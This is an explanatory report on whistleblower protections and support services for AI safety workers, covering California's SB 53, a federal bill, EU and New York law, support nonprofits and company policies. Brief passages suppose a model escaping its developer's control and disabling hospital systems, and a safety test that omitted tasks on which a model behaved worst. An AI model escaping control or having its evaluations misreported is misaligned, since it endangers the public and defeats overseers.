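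The law's main protection applies to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by losing control of a model, and injuries or property loss caused by the theft of model weights. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would almost certainly qualify, but an engineer who writes training code and notices a danger by chance might not.

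LawAI points out that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because they protect the model weights from theft. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. No court appears to have decided which reading is correct.

Other employees must rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute. It covers employees in every industry, but only when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. Neither law covers independent contractors, although a contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is really an employee. SB 53 does not protect the staff of outside evaluators such as METR from retaliation by the developer they are examining.

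### What a covered employee may report

SB 53 lets a covered employee report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This was new in California, but the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. There must be a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

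- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A model that helped a criminal run an enormous cyberattack would fall outside this definition if the criminal directed it throughout. A model that contributed to hundreds of deaths one at a time might also fall outside it, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. LawAI contrasts this with New York law, which can protect a report of serious harm to just one person.

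A high threshold keeps the law focused on disasters, but it is hard to apply to harm that has not happened yet. A researcher might think an accident would injure between 20 and 200 people. She needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is catastrophic, but she can't know in advance whether a judge will find her estimate reasonable.

A covered employee may also report violations of SB 53's other rules. Companies must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

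That last requirement partly closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified in 2025. An employee who tells the state that her company has broken its own safety framework is now reporting a legal violation, and section 1102.5 protects her even if she is not a covered employee. But if a company promises very little in its framework, its employees will have few violations of it to report.

### Whom she may tell

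SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The statute does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

The state's Office of Emergency Services is not on that list either, although companies must send their incident reports there. An employee can report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5, but has no clear protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

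Developers above the $500 million threshold must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Whoever makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, but a report accusing one of them need not go to that person.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a problem to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to sue for retaliation. If she honestly reports a weak concern and the company works out who she is, she may have no claim. Identifying her could be easy when only six people have seen a test result, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying.

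### What she can recover

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report was a contributing factor in the harm she suffered. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

SB 53's standard is much easier for a researcher to meet than the but-for test. Suppose a company fires her partly because she warned the attorney general and partly because she kept confidential files at home. Under SB 53, she does not have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not given the warning. The company has to prove that it would have fired her for the files alone, perhaps by showing that it had fired other people for the same thing.

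If a researcher wins her case, the court can make the company pay her attorney's fees. It can also order temporary relief early in the case if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. That order stays in force during an appeal. It could matter more than a final judgment to a researcher who can't go two years without a salary.

It is less clear how much money she could win. LawAI expects the Labor Code's existing remedies to apply, including damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not specifying compensatory or punitive damages or a time limit for suing, and predicts more litigation as a result. LawAI also considers the state's penalty for retaliation weak. The maximum is $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

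SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. The law does not protect statements to the public, so this rule alone would not have outlawed the ban on public criticism in OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements.

### The late amendments and the law's first year

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees of large developers, according to a California legislative analysis. A later legislative analysis mentions only employees and dates the Assembly's amendments to September 5, 2025, 24 days before Governor Newsom signed the bill. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

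The two analyses support that criticism for contractors. But "illusion" is too strong for the final law, because it protects safety researchers at frontier companies who report some dangers that break no law, which the general statute would not have done.

Protecting an employee from retaliation does not guarantee that anyone will act on her report. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information about employee reports every year. Until then, there is no official count of how many people have used the law.

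In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. As the title suggests, the law has companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and officials check their claims. The Carnegie group argues that California's early decisions will shape how it manages AI risks for years. These include which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The group also wants the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

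Whistleblowers can help with that last problem because officials can't easily tell what a company has left out of its disclosures, but an employee may know. Her report is useful only if someone at the office that receives it understands it. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to best practice, recommend that any agency receiving such reports have ready access to technical AI expertise.

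### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum computing power or revenue, so it would apply at a small startup as well as at OpenAI.

A worker could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. She would need only a reasonable belief that one of these had occurred, and would not have to estimate how many people might die.

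The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with the power to investigate or act. Like SB 53, it does not mention journalists or outside evaluators.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. That option could be valuable because OSHA rarely finds merit in similar complaints. She would have to show only that her report contributed to the retaliation. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No employment contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration first.

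OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill is better than California's SB 53 because the bill protects more people for a wider range of disclosures, and the two texts support that judgment. SB 53 is still better in some respects, since it requires large companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and allows temporary court orders on a showing of reasonable cause.

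### The attempts to pass it

Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The original bill already covered contractors, though Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

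In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. It isn't publicly clear who blocked it or why. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

A separate proposal in the House could weaken the protection Californians already have. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years and could be renewed. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the safety provisions in November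 and a possible floor vote in December.

The draft included its own whistleblower protections, so the effect would depend on the final wording. But California's general statute protects reports of lawbreaking, so if Congress canceled the state's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, employees would no longer have violations of those rules to report.

### What critics want changed

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to pass the federal bill, but their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is the most detailed criticism of it and recommends changes to nearly every part. Karl Koch and Abra Ganz worked on this analysis, the best-practice guide and the commentary by Sayidali and colleagues, so the three publications represent one group of critics.

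Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Under the bill, an employee would have to reasonably believe both that there was a danger and that the company had responded to it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they expect courts to take years to settle the meaning. In the meantime, a company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defense.

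The phrase also fits badly with the first warning an employee gives her manager, because a company that has only just learned of a danger has not had time to respond to it. Giving a company a chance to fix a problem before its staff go to a regulator makes some sense. But the bill could do that by asking employees to report internally first when it is safe, without casting doubt on whether the first report is protected.

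Gitau and colleagues also want to protect evaluators, by covering anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a nonpublic AI system or to safety information about it. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and METR pays its own staff. If a METR evaluator told Congress that a developer had hidden a bad test result, the developer could cut off her access without violating the bill.

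Congress has closed a similar gap before. After the Enron scandal, it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Labor Department officials read the law narrowly, and more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

Another concern is whether back pay would include equity, which makes up much of AI engineers' pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer earning that amount, half of it in equity, spent a year out of work, double back pay based only on her salary would come to $557,000, the same as she would have earned by staying. Counting equity would double the award. Ganz and Koch think courts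 would probably count it, but they want Congress to write it into the law.

Several other proposals respond to pressures that AI workers face:

- **Fines.** A company that retaliated could owe up to 1% of its worldwide revenue per violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. The bill currently contains no fine.
- **Visas.** Employers could not threaten a whistleblower's immigration status. Ganz and Koch would also let her stay in the country temporarily if there was reasonable cause to believe her allegation.
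- **Timing.** Courts would presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the company could rebut this.
- **Gag clauses.** It would be illegal to impose an agreement that discouraged reports, whether or not the company enforced it. The SEC already has such a rule for financial whistleblowing, and one case in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty.
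- **Routine safety work.** Ganz and Koch want laws to protect "duty speech", meaning warnings that an employee gives as part of her job. Otherwise a company could argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was only doing what it paid her to do.

The same critics seem undecided about public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect an employee who went public after official reports had failed, or when a danger was serious and imminent. Ganz and Koch recommended against such protection in their guide, published the same month, saying it was unprecedented in the United States.

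Federal employees already have some protection. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights. Because of the security risks, a workable rule for AI would have to protect warnings but not the release of unnecessary technical detail.

### The European Union and New York

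The EU's whistleblower directive, which member states put into effect through their own laws, covers many more people than either American text. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and former employees, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of a report. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report violations of the act.

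The directive covers reports of conduct that breaks EU law or defeats its purpose, so it can protect people who report dangers that a company could argue are technically legal. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so some practices that break no American law may violate EU law.

An employee can report inside the company or directly to the authorities. Public disclosure can also be protected, for example if the authorities failed to act or the danger to the public was imminent. Once the employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer must prove it had a legitimate reason for its action.

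The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Ganz and Koch advised on it. Anyone at a company that sells its models in Europe might have useful information for the AI Office, but an engineer in San Francisco would have great difficulty using a European employment law against her American employer. Under the directive, authorities must generally acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

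New York's attorney general accepts whistleblower reports through an online portal, but whistleblowers' protection comes from section 740 of the state's Labor Law. That section covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for imminent danger and some other circumstances.

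### One warning, told to four people

Suppose a safety researcher at a large AI company learns that the company lets its newest model run unmonitored on the open internet overnight. No American law forbids this, and the company has not promised in its safety framework to avoid it. Her tests suggest that the model could escape its controls and disable hospital systems, killing more than 50 people. She tells her manager, a regulator, a friend at an outside evaluator and a journalist.

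| Whom she tells | SB 53, in California | Federal bill, if enacted | New York law, if she worked there | EU directive, if she worked there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Protected | Protected if she reasonably believes the company has failed to respond appropriately | Protected | Protected if the practice violates the AI Act or defeats its purpose |
| Regulator | Protected if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected on the same condition | Protected, usually after she has tried to tell the company | Protected on the same condition |
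| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Generally not protected |
| Journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Sometimes protected, for example if official reports have failed |

California's general statute would not protect any of these conversations, because she is not reporting a violation of law. If she expected 30 serious injuries or deaths rather than more than 50, she would lose SB 53's protection but could still qualify under the New York law or the federal bill. If the company had promised constant human monitoring in its framework, any employee in California could safely report the broken promise to a manager or a government agency.

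The order in which she speaks matters too. If she goes to the journalist first and the attorney general a week later, the company can defend itself by saying that it fired her for the interview, though she might still show that her official report contributed to the decision.

The row for outside evaluators is the most relevant to the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR would not count as protected reports under SB 53 or the federal bill, even if talking to METR was his job. To use SB 53, he would need to show that he made a report to someone on its list, such as a manager, and that the report contributed to his dismissal. It is odd that an employee who tells an outside evaluator about a danger has less protection than one who tells her boss, since AI companies increasingly invite evaluators in to find problems.

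### Beri and Baker's study of 30 whistleblowers

There is little data on how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past cases from other fields. They chose 30 at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to record 58 pieces of information about each case.

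Seventeen of the whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation, and three more may have, which would bring the total to 67%, but information on those cases was missing. Whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of 43% to 57%, a range that also reflects missing information. Four people (13%) received death threats, including three who worked for private companies.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favors famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. The sample can't show how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation, because retaliation can make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and their employers punish 100 of them. If one in ten of those 100 becomes well known, but only one in a hundred of the rest does, a list of famous whistleblowers will contain 10 people who were punished and 9 who were not. More than half the list will have suffered retaliation,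 although the true rate was 10%.

The sample could also err in the other direction, because someone whose employer fired her before anyone heard her warning would probably never appear on a public list. Even without these problems, 30 cases would be too few to give a precise rate. The cases also differ from those at AI companies, since 43% involved government organizations and a fifth came from intelligence work.

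The study is more useful as a record of what can happen to whistleblowers and what they said influenced them. Fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40% of them, though all eventually spoke. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and money played some part in 27% of cases.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower program pay people 10% to 30% of any penalty that results from their information, as the SEC does. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers such a reward. A reward would do little for a researcher who reported a danger that broke no law, because there would be no penalty to share.

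## Support for people under pressure: lawyers, money, security and reporting services

A researcher can lose her legal protection by reporting a concern to the wrong person first, so she needs a lawyer before she speaks. Several nonprofits offer AI workers free legal advice, and some also help with living costs, therapy or security. Most of the AI-focused ones are only a few years old, and there is little public evidence of how the people they help have fared.

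### Who offers help

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a reasonable place to start for someone who doesn't know whom to ask. It answers technical questions anonymously and refers people to lawyers, but does not represent them. Karl Koch, one of the critics of the federal whistleblower bill, leads it with Maximilian Nebl. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, an older German nonprofit, hosts the project, which began in Berlin in 2024. AIWI was still active in October 2026, when Koch and Amber Scorah, a co-founder of the support group Psst, wrote about OpenAI's dismissals.

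AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide last changed in November 2025, compares three organizations that give AI insiders both legal advice and money:

| Organization | Services | Costs it can cover | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | Legal advice and help finding another lawyer | Outside lawyers and other legal expenses | Only legal issues in the United States |
| Psst | Legal advice and an encrypted "Safe" for storing concerns | Living costs, security, therapy, media training and career help | Small fund, with limited money for outside lawyers |
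| The Signals Network | Legal advice, safe housing and help in dealing with the media | The same range as Psst, plus outside lawyers | No long-term living costs |

None of the three charges for its help. Each offers an anonymous first consultation and decides case by case whom to fund. AIWI does not name the donors who provide the money. A whistleblower has reason to ask who they are, because her employer might later claim that a competitor was paying for her lawyer. OpenAI similarly suspected competitors of funding its nonprofit critics.

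LASST was one of the seven groups that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years of experience, founded it in 2024. Its defense fund can also help people who support a whistleblower, such as relatives and journalists, according to AIWI's *LASST* profile.

Psst accepts concerns about conduct that may be legal, a category that covers almost everything in AI, according to AIWI's profile of the group. Its Safe lets workers store a concern and wait to see whether someone else reports something similar. One engineer might know that her company skipped a test, while another knows the published results describe the test as complete. Together they have a much stronger case, and neither has to come forward alone. But the matching only works if several people at the same company use the Safe.

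The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers since 2017. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support groups, reports about 40 cases in a year for the network, a third of them (about 13) in technology. The directory does not count AI cases separately and gives no comparable figures for LASST or Psst.

General whistleblower groups have far more experience. The Government Accountability Project has defended more than 8,000 people over 40 years, usually at reduced rates, and the British group Protect advises on about 3,000 cases a year. Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, says about half its cases involve technology. It charges nothing except a small share of any reward from the SEC. AIWI says most of these general groups have no AI specialists and offers to supply some.

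Organizations that support whistleblowers can come under pressure too. After AIWI began urging companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The Information also reported the letter without naming the sender, so outsiders can't check what the company objected to.

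### From a first question to a report

Suppose an engineer notices that her company's safety test left out the tasks on which its newest model behaved worst. She doesn't know whether the omission was dishonest, careless or sensible.

She could start by asking AIWI's Third Opinion service when it is reasonable to drop tasks from this kind of test. AIWI would help her choose independent experts, put the question to them and send back their answers through an encrypted tool. An expert might explain that developers often remove tasks that turn out to be broken, in which case she could let the matter go. She should keep the question general, because AI safety is a small field and a detailed question could reveal where she works.

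A researcher who is still worried should take the details to a lawyer rather than to AIWI. AIWI warns that conversations with its staff about finding help are not legally privileged, so they could come out in a later court case. What she tells a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice is generally privileged. If her lawyer is at LASST, a company would have great difficulty getting those conversations by subpoena. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so she might still have to testify about what she saw.

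AIWI recommends contacting one support organization at a time unless the matter is urgent, so that fewer people know about the case. If LASST took on a researcher but could not pay her rent, it could ask another fund to do so. Support is worth arranging early because legal fees in retaliation cases can run from $20,000 to $200,000, by AIWI's estimate.

**Choosing whom to tell.** A lawyer could work out whether the engineer is a "covered employee" under California's SB 53, and whether the missing tasks broke a law or the company's safety framework. The engineer would also need to decide whether to tell the company first. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises insiders not to, especially if company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers represent the company.

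In support of this advice, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research finding that people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous. If nine in ten whistleblowers told their employer first, they would make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if telling a regulator carried the same risk. Most whistleblowers do seem to report internally first. According to the SEC's 2021 report, three-quarters of the people who received its rewards had first tried to resolve the problem within their organizations.

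A better legal reason not to rely on an internal report alone is that it does not qualify for the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that those protections cover only people who have reported to the SEC. If the engineer thought the company had misled investors about the test and told only its compliance department, she could not use that law.

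**Keeping evidence.** If the engineer emails the test results to herself, her employer may accuse her of removing confidential files, as Google accused Margaret Mitchell of doing. None of the funds in AIWI's guide will support the disclosure of information obtained illegally, for example by hacking.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law, protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not excuse unlawful access to the material, and it may not protect disclosures about a danger that breaks no law. It also doesn't stop an employer from firing a researcher for breaking its rules on copying files.

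A dated note of what she saw, whom she told and what they replied is usually safer. She can record a document's title and location without copying its contents, so that a regulator knows what to demand. She should write the note on her own device and ask her lawyer whether it contains anything confidential. Disappearing messages protect her if someone takes her phone, but the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 may have lost their best evidence by using them. Once she expects a lawsuit, deleting relevant messages could also damage her case.

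If a researcher loses her job, Psst or The Signals Network may cover some living costs while her case continues. Neither promises to replace her salary, and AIWI's list of covered expenses includes nothing to make up for lost equity. AIWI cites an estimate that whistleblowers' incomes average 7% to 10% less per year. A government reward could more than cover the loss, but only if her report leads to a penalty under a program that pays rewards.

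For a worker on a visa, immigration status may be more urgent than money. A worker on an H-1B, which many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. AIWI's guide doesn't mention immigration costs, though a fund that pays for outside lawyers could presumably pay for an immigration lawyer. She should ask about this before she reports, because 60 days is little time to find a lawyer, a grant and a job.

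### What companies promise their staff

In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In that version, OpenAI told staff that they had "a responsibility to speak up" about suspected misconduct (OpenAI, 2024). It released a revised version in January 2026, expanding the policy from 3 pages to 13.

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may go to government agencies, including California's attorney general. Staff can also report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", open at all hours since April 2024. OpenAI (2026) says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. Security officers also questioned the three researchers whom the company later fired over an alleged leak. An employee might reasonably ask whether the people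 who receive her complaint also investigate leaks.

AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive policy from any frontier company. OpenAI now treats AI safety as a separate category of concern with its own review process. It promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30. If a report alleges retaliation, discrimination or harassment, OpenAI also promises to check on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

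But AIWI found no way to appeal a decision and no commitment to several things SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things without listing them in the policy. AIWI also warned that because most US employment is at will, the promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable beyond what the law already requires.

OpenAI's policy protects raising concerns but forbids revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The company could therefore say that it fired the three researchers in October 2026 for mishandling information, and that it had kept its promise not to punish people for raising concerns. The policy gives the researchers no independent body that could decide whether that was true.

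Other companies have disclosed less. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had no public policy but had described three channels for reporting safety concerns. By January 2026 Anthropic had published a policy on violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google told the institute that its code of conduct was public and that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. AIWI counted xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies.

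The Future of Life Institute also scored the quality of eight companies' whistleblowing policies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), partly from the companies' own survey answers. Four companies received 10 points for letting an anonymous employee and an investigator exchange messages, one received 5 and three received none. Two-way messages matter because an investigator often needs to ask a follow-up question, and a one-way tip may lead to nothing. A zero could mean that a company lacks such a system or that it disclosed too little to earn a score.

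Only two of the eight companies received any points for having an outside provider run a reporting channel. An employee has more reason to trust a complaint system if the people running it don't answer to the managers she is accusing. Companies' broader safety plans offer little reassurance about this kind of independence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal auditors. The scores were based on written commitments, and a company may have auditors it does not mention.

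### What surveys of staff show

A good reporting policy does little for employees who don't know about it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. *AI Companies*, AIWI's open call for companies to publish their policies, doesn't give the number of people interviewed, so the finding can't support an industry-wide estimate.

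The comments from AIWI's anonymous survey are more informative about why people stay quiet. One respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically learned when an employee took whistleblowing training. If so, even finding out how to report a problem could draw attention to someone. Fear of subtle retaliation is hard for a policy to address, because an employee who gets duller projects after a complaint will struggle to prove why.

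In October 2026, Mousicos reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. Of those asked why, 42% feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity or vesting.

Those fears match the pressures that employers have used. But the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so it would count people who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim as well as people who kept quiet about a dangerous test result. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier companies. And someone who stays quiet in a meeting might still be willing to use a confidential reporting line.

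A survey by AIWI and Coventry University should be more useful. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure. Every question is optional, including the one about which company the person works for. No results appear to have been published yet.

AIWI will find it hard to check who the respondents are without making them easier to identify. On its recruitment page, it promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to detect impostors. It may mean only that it looks at the timing and patterns of answers without recording respondents' devices or locations. AIWI should explain the difference to people this worried about exposure.

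### The anonymous survival guide

*How to Stay Healthy and Well*, also known as "AI Lab Retaliation: A Survival Guide", is an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety. Its author claims to have faced a threat from the leader of a frontier AI company. The author wrote the guide after Suchir Balaji died and hints that his death may not have been suicide, but the public record gives little support for that suspicion.

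Much of the guide's practical advice is sensible. It recommends keeping devices updated, using a password manager and protecting accounts with physical security keys instead of codes sent by text message. It advises people under pressure to keep seeing friends, tell several trusted people roughly where they are, and post about a trip only after returning. For mental health care, it recommends licensed therapists over community coaches because therapists have a legal duty of confidentiality. It also warns that a journalist who keeps a source's name secret can't stop others from guessing it.

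The guide's advice on storing evidence is riskier. The author gave an encrypted archive to some friends and the password to others, so that the information would survive if anything happened to the author. But a friend with the archive and a friend with the password could open it together, perhaps by mistake. If the archive contains trade secrets, giving it to friends could also break the law or a nondisclosure agreement. Leaving a copy with a lawyer, which the guide also suggests, serves much of the same purpose with less legal risk.

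According to the guide, professional bodyguards cost in the "lower four figures" for 24 hours. At $2,000 a day, a week would cost $14,000 and a month $60,000. Few individuals could pay that for long, and neither could a small support fund. The author mostly used cheaper measures, such as paying for friends' meals and taxis to avoid being alone, and staying in a hometown where a friend's father was the retired police chief.

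The guide's most serious claims rest on one unnamed person's word. The author says the company leader avoided an explicit threat but said that other people might do unpredictable things out of love for the company. Readers have only the author's summary of this remark, which could have been a veiled threat or a clumsy expression of concern. The guide doesn't identify the leader or the company, so nobody can ask them for a reply. The author also says that police took a report and involved another agency. Police records could confirm that part of the story, but they wouldn't show that the complaint was true.

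The author also claims that a senior executive made it harder to hire a lawyer by consulting large law firms first. Lawyers who learn confidential information from a possible client often can't work for that person's opponent in the same dispute. An executive could therefore make several firms unavailable by calling each one and telling it a little about the case. To prevent this, the American Bar Association's model ethics rules deny protection to anyone who contacts a lawyer just to disqualify that lawyer. But a firm could rarely prove that motive and might prefer to turn the new client away.

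Large firms may also have an ordinary reason to refuse. They often work for AI companies, or hope to, and would turn down a case against one even if the company hadn't interfered. The author reports that one firm completed its intake process and then discovered an earlier call from an executive, which is more specific than a general refusal. An email from that firm would be useful evidence, but the author hasn't published one. Whatever the cause, the suggestion to try smaller firms and get written confirmation that there is no conflict before giving details is reasonable. The author's own lawyers agreed to ask permission before going over a monthly spending limit.

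The author co-founded a nonprofit called More Light to connect people in this position with lawyers, security experts and therapists. At the time of the guide, it was still looking for co-founders and arranging a way to accept tax-deductible donations. The author was living on savings, and a California lawyer was collecting donations for the author's own security. The guide does not state how many people More Light had helped, and AIWI's directory does not list it. Someone who needs help quickly would do better to start with an established group.

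### Lessons from climate science and public health

Climate scientists faced legal pressure long before most AI safety researchers did. In 2010 Virginia's attorney general demanded the University of Virginia's records about Michael Mann, a climate scientist who had worked there. The university fought the demand and won. An advocacy group then sought Mann's emails under the state's public records law, and in 2014 the Virginia Supreme Court let the university withhold them.

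The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund grew out of a 2011 effort to raise money for climate scientist Michael Mann's legal costs. It now gives climate scientists free legal advice and publishes guides on handling records requests and harassment. LASST is the closest equivalent in AI safety. A permanent fund has an advantage over a collection for one person because its lawyers see similar demands repeatedly and scientists can call them before a deadline passes. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who could not find an insurer after OpenAI subpoenaed him, would have benefited from knowing in advance that someone would pay his legal costs.

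Personal attacks on public health researchers increased during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about the disease, and 15% said they had received death threats. People who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to answer, so the true rate could be lower. Dutch universities and research bodies responded in 2022 with SafeScience, a service that advises threatened researchers on whom to call and their employers on what to do.

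Academic AI researchers could use the same arrangements with little change. A university can screen a professor's email for threats, remove her office address from its website and pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena. METR and other evaluators could do something similar for their staff, although a small nonprofit might need to share the service with other organizations.

These arrangements work less well at AI companies because they depend on the employer supporting the researcher. A company will often do that when a stranger sends threats, and Anthropic and OpenAI already employ security teams, but it will not when it is the one threatening to dismiss the researcher. A company employee therefore needs a lawyer and a source of money independent of the employer, which a professor with a supportive university might never need.

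### Evidence that support works

The best evidence for internal reporting systems comes from outside AI. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This suggests that an active reporting system helps a company catch problems early, though well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer violations. The result doesn't show whether the employees who made the reports kept their jobs.

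AIWI examined six publicly named whistleblowers in AI and found that all had tried internal channels first. Some change at the company followed in every case, but six well-known cases probably overstate the chance of success. AIWI says the case of Timnit Gebru, one of the six, contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit, but she had already lost her job.

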